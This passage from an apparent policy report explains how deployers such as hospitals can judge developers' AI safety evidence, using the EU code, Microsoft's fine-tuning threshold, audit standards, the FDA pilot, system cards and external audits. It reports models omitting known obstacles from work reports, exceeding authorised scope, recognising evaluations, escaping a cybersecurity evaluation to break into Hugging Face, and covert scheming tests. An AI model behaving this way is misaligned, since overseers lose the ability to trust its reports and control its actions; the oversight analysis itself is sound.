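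Obtaining the weights would not be enough either. According to the chapter, evaluating a model properly can require, depending on the risk, its internal activations, its raw outputs before they become text, a version with as few safeguards as possible, relevant training data and earlier test results. The team also needs enough computing power and time, and the chapter considers 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks. A hospital that downloads a developer's published weights still doesn't have the training data or the test records.

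The text lists the situations in which a company can presume visibility, but it does not rule out proving visibility in another way. The rule about safety margins also mentions a lack of information about the reference model, which would be odd if only complete information qualified. A bank with a detailed system card, contractual access to test records and a long history of its own tests could try to argue that it has visibility.

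A deployer's own assessment would usually fail for systemic risks. A bank that sees only a model's outputs, for example, can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter in front of it, so it can't predict what would happen if someone got past the filter. Even developers, with all their access, have trouble finding everything a model can do.

How much visibility a deployer needs depends on the claim it wants to accept, and narrower claims require less. To find out how often an AI scribe omits a symptom, a hospital needs recordings and notes, and the model's weights would add very little. For claims about weapons or loss of control, a strict reading of the condition would stop nearly every deployer from relying on the developer, but those deployers could not do the assessment themselves either. Their only options are to rely on the developer or an outside evaluator with the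 necessary access, or not to use the model.

### Microsoft's threshold for changed models

A deployer may also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the deployer's own data. The deployer then uses a different model from the one the developer tested, and someone has to decide how much the model can change before the deployer can no longer rely on those tests.

Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026), Microsoft runs a new assessment for severe risks if it fine-tunes its own or another company's model with more than one third of the computing power that went into the base model. Companies often keep the base model's computing power secret. If Microsoft doesn't know it, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations.

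The default is cautious for the largest models. If another company trained its model with 10²⁶ operations and kept the figure secret, one third of that figure would be ten times the default, so Microsoft would run its assessment much earlier than the main rule requires. The default would be too lenient for a model trained with only 3 × 10²⁴ operations, but Microsoft intends it for frontier models, which are unlikely to be that small.

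Crossing the threshold triggers what Microsoft calls a leading indicator assessment. Its staff run benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, software engineering, and planning with tools. They use only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70 percent, because easier tests could not distinguish strong models from very strong ones. If the model shows frontier capabilities, a deeper assessment follows, with attempts to draw out its full abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Models covered by the framework go through the first assessment again at least every six months.

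Although computing power is a sensible measure of how much more capable a model may have become, it is a poor guide to whether the safeguards still work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning a model for better performance can weaken its safety, especially when the weights are open. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand consultations will use far less than one third of the original computing power, yet it may still make the model more willing to answer requests that the developer trained it to refuse. Staying below Microsoft's threshold is therefore no reason to assume that the developer's refusal results still apply.

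Microsoft does not offer the threshold as a general test of safety. A broader governance programme covers the models that fall below it. In the framework, Microsoft also expects those who build its models into systems to do further testing for risks that depend on the setting, such as bias. Microsoft is the developer here, and it is telling its customers that its own evaluations will not cover these risks.

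### What auditors require of a company's own auditors

Financial auditors have long had to decide when to use work done inside the company they are examining. Suppose an external auditor is checking the accounts of a retailer whose internal auditors have already tested its payment controls. Repeating the tests would be expensive, but the internal auditors work for the retailer. International Standard on Auditing 610 (ISA 610) sets out how the external auditor should proceed.

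The external auditor first evaluates the internal audit department's objectivity, its competence, and whether it takes a systematic and disciplined approach, including quality control. Objectivity depends on the department's position in the company and on whether its rules protect it from pressure. If the department falls short on any of the three criteria, the external auditor may not use its work, however strong it is on the others.

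Even if an internal audit department passes, the external auditor can rely on it only within limits. The external auditor must do more of the work directly when it requires more judgment or when the risk of a serious error in the accounts is higher. The external auditor must also test the internal auditors' work, including by repeating some of it, and remains solely responsible for the final opinion.

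Deployers could apply the same three points to a developer's safety team. To judge objectivity, a hospital could ask whom the team reports to and whether it has ever delayed a release. Microsoft's framework provides a small piece of such evidence, because experts independent of the team developing the model decide whether to bring in outside evaluators. On competence, the EU code suggests qualifications for evaluators, such as a doctorate relevant to the risk or three years of work in the field. On method, the code requires tests that are accurate in their own terms, informative about behaviour outside the test and repeatable by others.

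The rule about judgment also applies well here. Whether a developer encrypts stored recordings is mostly a matter of fact, but whether its clinical notes are "acceptable" depends on what the reviewers thought mattered, so a hospital should do more of its own checking before relying on the second claim.

Repeating part of the work is much harder for a deployer. An external auditor can examine the company's records and re-run a sample of the internal auditors' tests, and can refuse to give a clean opinion if the company obstructs this. A hospital that uses an OpenAI model usually has no such right, and often has no contract with OpenAI at all. It may be able to repeat a published test through the API, though OpenAI could have used a different version of the model or different settings. A deployer that can't repeat any of the work has to judge the developer's safety team largely from the developer's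 own description of it. Outside verification, where it exists, can partly make up for this.

### The FDA's attempt to certify developers

If a developer's way of working is good enough, a regulator might approve the developer and spend less time on each product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, tried this with medical software between 2017 and 2022. pharmaphorum's *FDA drops PreCert report, new digital health guidances* (2022) describes the idea as certifying companies and their internal processes instead of individual devices and apps.

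The FDA took this approach because it believed that its rules, which dated from 1976, did not suit software, which can change every few weeks, far more often than companies redesign a pacemaker. Under the new scheme, it would first appraise a company's "culture of quality and organizational excellence". The scheme still required some product evidence, since an approved company's products would get a shorter review before sale and the company would monitor their performance afterwards.

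The appraisals used indicators of how a company worked. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* quotes some of them, including whether a company's repair process promptly fixes software faults everywhere the product is installed. That information would be useful to a hospital considering any AI supplier, but it doesn't measure how many faults there are.

The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), describes how the agency tested precertification. Staff returned to applications the FDA had already reviewed and checked whether a summary of a company's appraisal could have replaced some of the usual software documents. They also compared new applications from volunteers with "mock" applications prepared under the scheme. All the real products still went through the ordinary review, so patient safety did not depend on the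 test.

The most useful finding for deployers came from the comparison with old applications. Reviewers could work with a bare statement that a company was certified, as long as they weren't expected to examine the basis for it. They could also work with a detailed report of the appraisal, which they could examine for the device in question. High-level summaries were the hardest to work with and "prompted more questions than they answered", especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal themselves. Much of what developers tell their customers about safety management is similar to these summaries, longer than a certificate but without enough detail to check.

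The pilot ended without establishing whether good companies reliably make safe software. It had nine participants, because a federal agency needs special approval to collect the same information from ten or more. The FDA could use the scheme only for applications in its "De Novo" route for new types of device, and few suitable products came up. Any conditions the FDA set when authorising one of them would also have covered later, equivalent devices from companies that nobody had appraised. The FDA also had no power to demand extra information. The participants volunteered a lot, but in such different forms that the FDA struggled to turn it into a consistent method.

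The FDA concluded that the scheme was not practical under existing law and that a new approach would need legislation. That conclusion concerns the FDA's legal powers and does not settle whether the idea is sound. A deployer is in some ways freer than the FDA was, since it can write the information it wants into a contract. But the FDA and nine willing companies could not produce a consistent way to score organisational quality in five years, and a hospital's procurement office is unlikely to do better with a questionnaire.

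### How the tests compare

| Test | What it judges | What the relying party has to see | What prompts another look |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, Appendix 2 | One model version against another, for one risk | The reference model's characteristics; visibility is presumed only with full information | The reference model loses its status |
| Microsoft's framework | How far fine-tuning may have changed a model | The computing power used, or a default figure | Fine-tuning above one third of the base model's computing power; six months passing |
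| ISA 610 | The people who did the work and their method | The work itself, some of which the auditor repeats | A new audit |
| FDA pilot | A company's processes | Indicators that the company supplies | A change in the company's indicators or its products' performance |

The EU code and Microsoft's framework rely mainly on product evidence, while ISA 610 and the FDA pilot rely mainly on process evidence. Each kind of evidence has a gap that the other could fill. A benchmark comparison under the EU code is weak evidence if the people who ran it were careless or under pressure to release, and ISA 610 covers both risks. But a good safety team doesn't ensure that last year's results apply to this year's model.

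These schemes treat missing information very differently. The EU code requires a wider safety margin and Microsoft substitutes a cautious number, so both make the test harder to pass. An auditor who can't establish that the internal team is objective may not use its work at all. In the FDA pilot, the gaps remained unfilled. For a deployer, who will nearly always lack some information, the EU and Microsoft approaches look the most practical. For example, if a developer won't disclose how it chose its test recordings, the deployer could accept its error rate only for notes that a clinician reviews.

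None of the four proposals would have caught the interpreter's mistakes that two AI scribes copied into their notes. The EU code comes closest because it calls for evaluators to record how the test environment differs from the real one, though only a hospital that knows its own clinics can use that record.

### Would developers relax if deployers checked more?

Stricter conditions for reliance require deployers to check more, which could lead developers to do less safety work themselves. Fast Company's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* gives the example of a law that made restaurants inspect every ingredient but required nothing of suppliers. Suppliers might then relax their quality control because they would expect restaurants to catch any problem.

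One of the three researchers behind *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* wrote the article. The 2025 preprint by Laufer and colleagues, since published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, models a game between a developer of general-purpose AI and a "domain specialist" that adapts the technology for one market. The specialist is closer to an integrator such as Nabla than to a hospital. The developer moves first and sets the technology's initial levels of safety and performance. The specialist can then add to each, and the two share the revenue. A regulator may set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

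An earlier version of the paper, also by Laufer and colleagues, includes a simpler game in which safety is the only thing the companies choose. If β₀ is the level of safety the developer reaches, β₁ the level of the finished product and δ the developer's share of revenue, then with all the other quantities set to one the profits are:

Developer: δβ₁ − β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

Safer products earn more, and each further improvement in safety costs more than the last. Suppose the two companies split the revenue equally. With no regulation, each finds it worthwhile to contribute 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5.

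Now the regulator requires the specialist, and only the specialist, to sell nothing below 0.49. This looks harmless, since the product was already safer than that. But the developer can now contribute nothing at all. The specialist must then climb the whole way to 0.49 alone, which leaves it a tiny profit, and a tiny profit is better than leaving the market. The developer saves its costs and still collects half the revenue. The formulas give these results:

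| Rule | Developer's contribution | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The loss of safety here is small, but a weaker rule reduces safety more. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires, and at the lower end the product loses about a quarter of its safety. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire in this game. Laufer and colleagues prove that a harmful minimum exists however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets some of it. The same holds in the fuller game, which includes performance, if the market would have produced some safety without regulation and pursuing safety and performance together isn't too expensive.

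The last row of the table shows a more hopeful finding. When both companies face a suitable minimum, the product is safer and both earn more. Without regulation to make it binding, a promise would not achieve this, because the specialist would gain by cutting its contribution at the end, and the developer, expecting this, would cut its own first.

How much this means for reliance depends on the game's assumptions. The game treats safety as one quantity that either company can supply, so the specialist can always make up what the developer leaves out if it spends enough. A hospital, by contrast, can review every note but can't retrain the model to stop inventing sentences. The specialist also knows exactly how safe the technology is when it arrives, whereas a real deployer has to find out. A developer that expects nobody to check has even more reason to skimp on safety.

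The game also has only one developer. In a market with several, a deployer that tested products could buy from the safest developer, and its checks might then push developers to do more safety work. Laufer and colleagues leave competition to future research. They also caution that the game does not measure the effect of any existing law. Their evidence is mathematical and includes no observations of how AI companies have reacted to real rules.

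The reverse worry is that deployers will relax if the law lets them leave safety to developers. In the earlier version, Laufer and colleagues warn that regulating developers alone could give a "free pass" to companies that profit from risky uses. Their game doesn't produce this effect. When the specialist faces no minimum higher than the developer's, it adds the same amount of safety however much the developer has done, because each extra unit earns the same revenue. If customers cared less about further improvements once a product was fairly safe, the specialist would add less. Better evidence for the worry comes from practice. South Wales Police, for example, failed to check its facial recognition software for bias.

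The incentive argument is therefore strongest against a low minimum that falls on deployers alone. It is weaker against checks that a deployer chooses to make, particularly if the deployer can refuse the product after a bad result. Even in the game, the developer can't neglect safety so badly that the specialist would rather leave the market, because then neither company earns anything. A hospital group that refused to renew a contract without the developer's test results would apply the same pressure, though a single clinic with no good alternative might have to renew anyway.

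## How to read the developer's own safety evidence

A hospital that has a developer's test results still has to work out which of them apply to its own plans. Most of the results it can get are in the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's evaluations and safeguards at release. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section on health is about two pages long, and the assessment of severe risks does not begin until page 71. It is safer to start from the deployment and look for evidence on one particular claim, because someone who reads from the front hoping for reassurance will probably find some.

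### Matching a claim to a planned use

The deployer begins by writing down the claim it needs, in a form that a test could show to be false. "The model is safe" is too vague. "The scribe leaves out a reported symptom in fewer than one note in 200" is specific enough. The deployer then looks for the developer's evidence on that claim and compares the test with the planned use on five points:

- Version: did the developer test the exact model that the deployer will run?
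- Safeguards: did the test include the same filters, refusal training and monitoring?
- Tools: could the tested model browse the web, run code or change records, and will the deployed one be able to?
- Language: did the test use the languages and dialects that the deployer's users speak?
- Users: did the requests come from people like the deployer's own staff and patients?

A result can still be useful despite a difference on one of these points. A British hospital might accept a test in American English after trying a few recordings of its own, but the same test would be little help with consultations in Spanish. If a difference could plausibly change the result, the deployer can narrow the claim, ask the developer for a closer test or run its own check.

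System cards also change after publication. In the change log for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) records that on 22 September, 19 days after release, it corrected the model's HealthBench scores because the earlier evaluations had been misconfigured. That day it also noted that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developer and users intend, and had put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. A hospital that copied a HealthBench score into its safety file in early September may have the wrong number. It should save a dated copy of the card, and check the log before it reuses a figure or compares two models.

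### A worked example with GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in two versions on 17 November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Astra is for the hardest projects and Sol is for everyday work. Suppose a hospital wants to build an agent on Sol that works overnight, turning clinic notes into referral letters, booking the appointments and leaving staff a report of what it did.

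The hospital's IT department needs to know how much damage the agent could do if someone hijacked it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's conclusion in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that both versions meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra had reached that threshold earlier. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that this meant GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security holes and work out how to attack secure systems without step-by-step human help.

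This claim also holds for the hospital. It covers Sol by name, which not every finding in the card does. For example, Astra meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, but Sol doesn't. OpenAI's safeguards may block most attempts to use the hacking ability, but the hospital should plan for them to fail when it decides what its agent can reach. Differences in language and users matter little, since an attacker can choose what to type. Tools matter more, and the hospital controls those. It can accept OpenAI's finding, which it could hardly have tested itself, and connect the agent only to the notes and the booking system. If OpenAI has overestimated the model, the hospital loses only some convenience.

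The staff who read the morning report need a different claim, that the agent tells them when it has failed to complete a referral. The nearest reassuring finding does not support this claim, because it only compares models: both versions performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly in agentic work. It gives no rate of unreported failures. The tests for deceiving users in the GPT-6 Astra card include one on coding and one with a broken search tool, and neither closely resembles a referral that fails because a clinic has no free appointments. OpenAI also warns that the new versions "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

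The warning is more useful to the hospital than the reassurance, because a model that hides obstacles in one setting may well hide them in another. Staff should therefore compare each report with the booking system. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence about other settings, especially because OpenAI saw more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised when it was being evaluated.

Broad safety summaries are particularly hard to apply to a specific deployment. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. Yet Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulated tests. Such attacks reach a target through software it depends on. Both findings can be true because they come from different tests,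 and a deployer has to judge which test is closer to its own use.

### Results with and without safeguards

A developer can test a model without its safeguards to find out what it can do, or with them to find out what users can get it to do. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should report both. They illustrated the point with four models, now old. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

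| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

A reader who saw only the knowledge scores would think GPT-4o and o1 were about equally dangerous. The compliance scores alone make o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro look similar, although o1 would be the more knowledgeable assistant for someone who got past its safeguards. Bowen and colleagues present this as a demonstration of the method, not a formal assessment of the models.

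The results a deployer needs most depend on who controls the safeguards. A hospital that uses a model on the developer's servers mainly needs results from tests with safeguards, provided it gets the same ones. Results from tests without safeguards better reflect what a company will be running if it downloads the weights or fine-tunes the model. The hospital should look at those results too, because safeguards can fail. OpenAI found that both versions of GPT-6.2 had become easier to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their safeguards, and then adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests.

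Safeguards on the same model can also differ between customers. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. A hospital's poisons unit, which has good reasons to ask about toxic chemicals, would want to know whether its account might be flagged.

The difference between the two kinds of result also matters when interpreting incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented this. If so, the incident is better evidence of what the models could do than of what an ordinary customer would have encountered. But OpenAI already knew how the attack had gone when it ran those tests, and a new attack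 is harder to stop.

### The assumptions behind a test

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers usually test for dangerous abilities. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm and design "proxy" tasks to stand in for the harmful ones. They then try to get the model to do these tasks. If it can't, they treat this as a sign that the model is safe to release.

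That conclusion holds only if the evaluators thought of every relevant route to harm. Success on the proxy must also be necessary for success at the harmful task, since otherwise a model that fails the proxy might still cause harm in another way. Finally, the evaluators must have done enough elicitation, meaning work to bring out the model's full capability, because a model that fails after one careless prompt may succeed with better instructions and tools.

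Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is people misusing the model. Evaluators can study what attackers know and give themselves advantages attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. They see no clear way to justify the assumptions for a model that causes harm on its own initiative, because it might use a method no human has considered. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend their assumptions, and to halt development when the defence is inadequate. A deployer has no such power, but it can ask the developer for a list of its assumptions before signing a contract.

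Ordinary quality tests rest on similar assumptions. If an integrator reports that its scribe leaves out symptoms in 1 percent of test consultations, the hospital should ask whether the test included interpreters, and whether actors reading scripts in a quiet room are a fair substitute for patients on a ward. A developer testing for dangerous abilities should elicit the strongest performance it can from the model, because an attacker might. The hospital instead needs to know how well the scribe writes notes with its ordinary settings. If the integrator spent weeks tuning its prompts for the test, the hospital may never see results that good.

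Barnett and Thiergart concede that nobody can yet justify many of these assumptions well. A deployer that insisted on full justification could rely on almost nothing, so it would do better to treat an unsupported assumption like any other missing information and accept a narrower claim.

### Why good test results are not enough

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. According to DeepMind, a model would need both stealth on a par with the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which means knowing enough about its own circumstances to act on them. DeepMind offered test results as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both abilities.

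Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the argument as outsiders in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first read the case and wrote down their doubts separately, so that they would not influence one another. Then they checked the case's scope and logic, made their own model of the system and how it could cause harm, weighed the evidence, and built the strongest arguments they could against the conclusion.

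For each claim, Barrett and colleagues asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests required the same insight, that the model had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so they counted about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tests gave DeepMind meaningful support. They concluded that the results were moderate evidence that the model did not show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked them in real use.

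The reviewers also challenged the idea that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty code. Neither failure depended on anyone hiding anything. These examples count more against DeepMind's headline claim, which covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, than against its narrower argument about scheming. Knight Capital's loss is also well below the $1 billion that the reviewers chose as a mark of severe harm.

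Their most important objection for deployers is that DeepMind relied on product evidence alone. They argue that even excellent test scores would leave four gaps, which only process evidence can fill:

- Version control. Developers keep updating models between major releases. Unless they control each change and repeat the tests, results for one version guarantee nothing about the next.
- The testing software. It may contain faults, and a model that the developer uses internally might be able to tamper with it.
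- Governance. Test scores don't show whether anyone has the authority to stop a release when there is commercial pressure to go ahead.
- Staff competence and safety culture. Other safety-critical industries require people in safety roles to prove their competence, and the reviewers find no comparable framework for AI evaluation.

On competence, Barrett and colleagues cite DeepMind's remarks that its human comparison scores need "a pinch of salt" and that its thresholds are "somewhat arbitrary". They would expect a proper competence scheme to catch such problems before anyone used the results as safety evidence. This argument is weaker than their point about version control, because the remarks could equally come from competent staff who honestly reported the limits of their work. The lack of process evidence in a published paper also doesn't prove that DeepMind has no such processes, but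 a deployer can't rely on processes it has no evidence of.

Statistics also limit what tests can show. The reviewers note that a system able to cause severe harm typically needs a failure probability of around one in a billion. If a model passes *n* independent trials without a failure, a standard calculation gives 95 percent confidence that its failure probability is below about 3/*n*. Reaching one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure, so tests can't support DeepMind's claim at that standard. They can realistically support the hospital's claim of fewer than one faulty note in 200. That would take about 600 notes in a row without a fault, and they would have to resemble the notes the hospital expects in practice.

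DeepMind explained the intent behind its main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft. Part of its answer is already in the safety case, where it acknowledged that AI systems may act too fast for human overseers, that companies may supervise them less closely than they supervise employees, and that better supporting software might improve the test results. It still expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months.

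The reviewers judged the case by the standard for supporting a deployment decision, which is severe for a research paper. They could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case for such a decision or meant it as research. They also praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, and attributed the argument's gaps to the state of the field.

Recommendations written for developers also give deployers some good questions to ask. Which version does the evidence cover, and how did the developer choose the pass marks? Which part of the argument does the developer consider weakest? What change to the model or its use would make the conclusion invalid? Deployers can use the answer to the last question to decide when to read the evidence again.

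### How much developers disclose

Developers' published policies supply only some of the missing process evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 paper by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scores 12 companies' frameworks for managing severe risks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a company identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risk. Each score comes with reasons and quotations, so a deployer can look up the commitment it cares about.

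Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so impossible standards alone don't explain the low scores. The gap between the best available practices and the median was widest in governance, at 75 percent versus 20 percent. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero.

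The researchers scored companies on their written commitments, so a score of 18 percent does not mean that a company does 18 percent of what it should. It may do more than it has promised, or less. The researchers also checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The scores are most useful for showing how little an outsider can hold a company to. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation, and a company that has promised only that it "may consider" a pause would hardly violate that commitment by not pausing.

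A rating of company policies is a poor guide to individual products. A deployer choosing a product can learn more from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores what developers disclose about their models, and the AI Agent Index, which documents particular agents.

### When OpenAI's own tests stopped a release

Written commitments can't show whether a company will act on a bad test result. A decision OpenAI made in September 2026 is better evidence. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company abandoned the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within the scope users had authorised and on telling them what work it had done.

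GPT-6.1 Astra was better in other ways. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes progress on "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. The improvement and the fault may be connected, since a model that keeps going past an obstacle may also keep going when it should ask permission. Jain said the right balance was hard to find. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, though the original *Wall Street Journal* report did not identify them.

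An outsider can reasonably infer that OpenAI's tests sometimes detect a decline in safety, and that the company is sometimes willing to give up a launch because of one. News of the withdrawal came out a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, which was an awkward time for it. For a hospital asking whether OpenAI's safety team has ever held up a release, this case is one example.

A deployer can't infer that the safety team has a veto, because the reports don't establish who made the decision or whether senior managers wanted a different one. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in and another incident in which one of its models accessed an Australian health database, and it might have released the model on the same results under less scrutiny. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since an agent that exceeds its instructions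 is a bad product. Outsiders don't know the two evaluations or their pass marks, so they can't tell how bad a model has to be before OpenAI withholds it.

The decision doesn't guarantee anything about the next model either. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they report their work, which resembles one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 off the market. The problem may be milder in GPT-6.2 than in GPT-6.1, but a deployer would need comparable figures for both to know. The hospital with the overnight referral agent has some reason to believe that OpenAI looks for misleading reports, but it still has to check the agent's reports against the booking system.

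## How outside verification can support reliance

A hospital that reads OpenAI's system card depends on OpenAI both to run the tests properly and to describe them fairly. An outside evaluator can reduce that dependence, but the reduction varies a great deal, and deployers often never see what the evaluator found.

### What an outsider can check

The simplest check is whether a test happened as the developer reported it. The evaluator reruns a sample of the developer's tests on the same model and compares the results. A match suggests that the developer reported those results honestly, but it doesn't show that the tests were good. For example, if a test for misleading reports contains only coding tasks, an evaluator who reproduces the score learns nothing new about how the model handles referral letters.

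Testing the same claim in a different way can be more informative. For example, the results of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks were less reassuring about GPT-6 Astra than OpenAI's own summary. A disagreement like this at least shows a deployer where to look more closely. If two methods agree, the claim depends less on the peculiarities of either one, although they can both miss the same problem.

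An evaluator can also check whether the developer follows its own rules by reading release checklists and decision records and interviewing staff. A published policy may describe a review that staff skip when a launch is running late, and a customer has almost no way to find out.

Evaluators sometimes review a developer's whole argument. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models, up to and including Claude Opus 4.6, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read that part of the report along with unpublished material from Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. The risk may still be very low, but a deployer can't conclude that from Anthropic's report alone.

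METR (2026) published two versions of this review, one of the report as METR first received it and one that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make. It recommended the first version to readers. Readers who see only a corrected report get a better argument but don't learn what an outside reviewer thought of the first attempt.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an outside check deserves. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous verification of a leading developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep access to non-public information. The auditor also compares the developer's systems and practices with relevant standards. Each audit would state its AAL, and at lower levels the auditor takes more of what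 the company says on trust.

| Level | Time | What the auditor can see | What a deployer could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Outputs from several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Standard tests found no glaring problem in that system |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; safety cases; decision records; staff in several departments | The tests in the sample are genuine, and the developer followed its release rules in the cases examined |
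| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and their training data; safety decisions as they happen; all relevant staff | The claim is very likely true and still current, barring highly sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus computing hardware, tamper-evident logs and facilities at short notice | The claim holds even if the company is trying hard to cheat |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing through an API produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That finding is useful to a hospital's IT department, but it doesn't show that the system lacks the ability, since more skilful testing might have revealed it. The auditor also wouldn't notice if the company's documents differed from its practice. Brundage and colleagues concede that some fields would not call such a short engagement an audit,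 so a deployer that sees the word in a press release should ask which assurance level the audit met.

An AAL-2 audit would resolve more of the questions that a system card leaves open. The auditor repeats some of the developer's tests, looks for signs that the developer published only favorable results, and compares statistical "signatures" to confirm that customers are getting the model the auditor examined. A hospital using an API would struggle to confirm which model it is getting. The auditor still assumes that the sample is representative and that nobody is hiding anything.

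At AAL-3, deployers mainly gain a conclusion that stays up to date, because a certificate would lapse automatically when something important changed. AAL-4 is for situations with much higher stakes, such as an agreement between the United States and China, and few hospitals would need it.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They considered the top two levels infeasible for now, and possible in 2027 only if significant investment began soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million dollars a year for the levels above. A single clinic could not afford such an audit, but the cost is small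 for a developer that can spread it over thousands of customers.

A hospital could not learn its scribe's omission rate from an audit at any of the four levels, because the audits examine the developer, not the integrator's product in the hospital's own clinics.

### How much access evaluators get

An auditor's confidence depends on what the developer lets it see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access that an evaluator can receive, AL1 to AL3. These are easy to confuse with the assurance levels (AALs), which describe how confident a reader can be in the result.

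- **AL1:** The evaluator sends requests and reads the outputs, including the model's written reasoning. It can also test versions without safety training and switch off the filters. It gets only basic information about training data and the developer's own tests.
- **AL2:** The evaluator can also fine-tune the model and see the probability that the model gave to each piece of text it produced. The developer describes its own test methods in detail.
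- **AL3:** The evaluator can examine and change the model's internal states, and it receives the developer's full test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data.

At AL1 an evaluator can only sample the model's outputs, and no set of prompts covers everything users might type. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss, so a low score at AL2 is better evidence that the model lacks the ability. The evaluator can also use the model's output probabilities to estimate how often it would give a dangerous answer, without waiting for one to appear.

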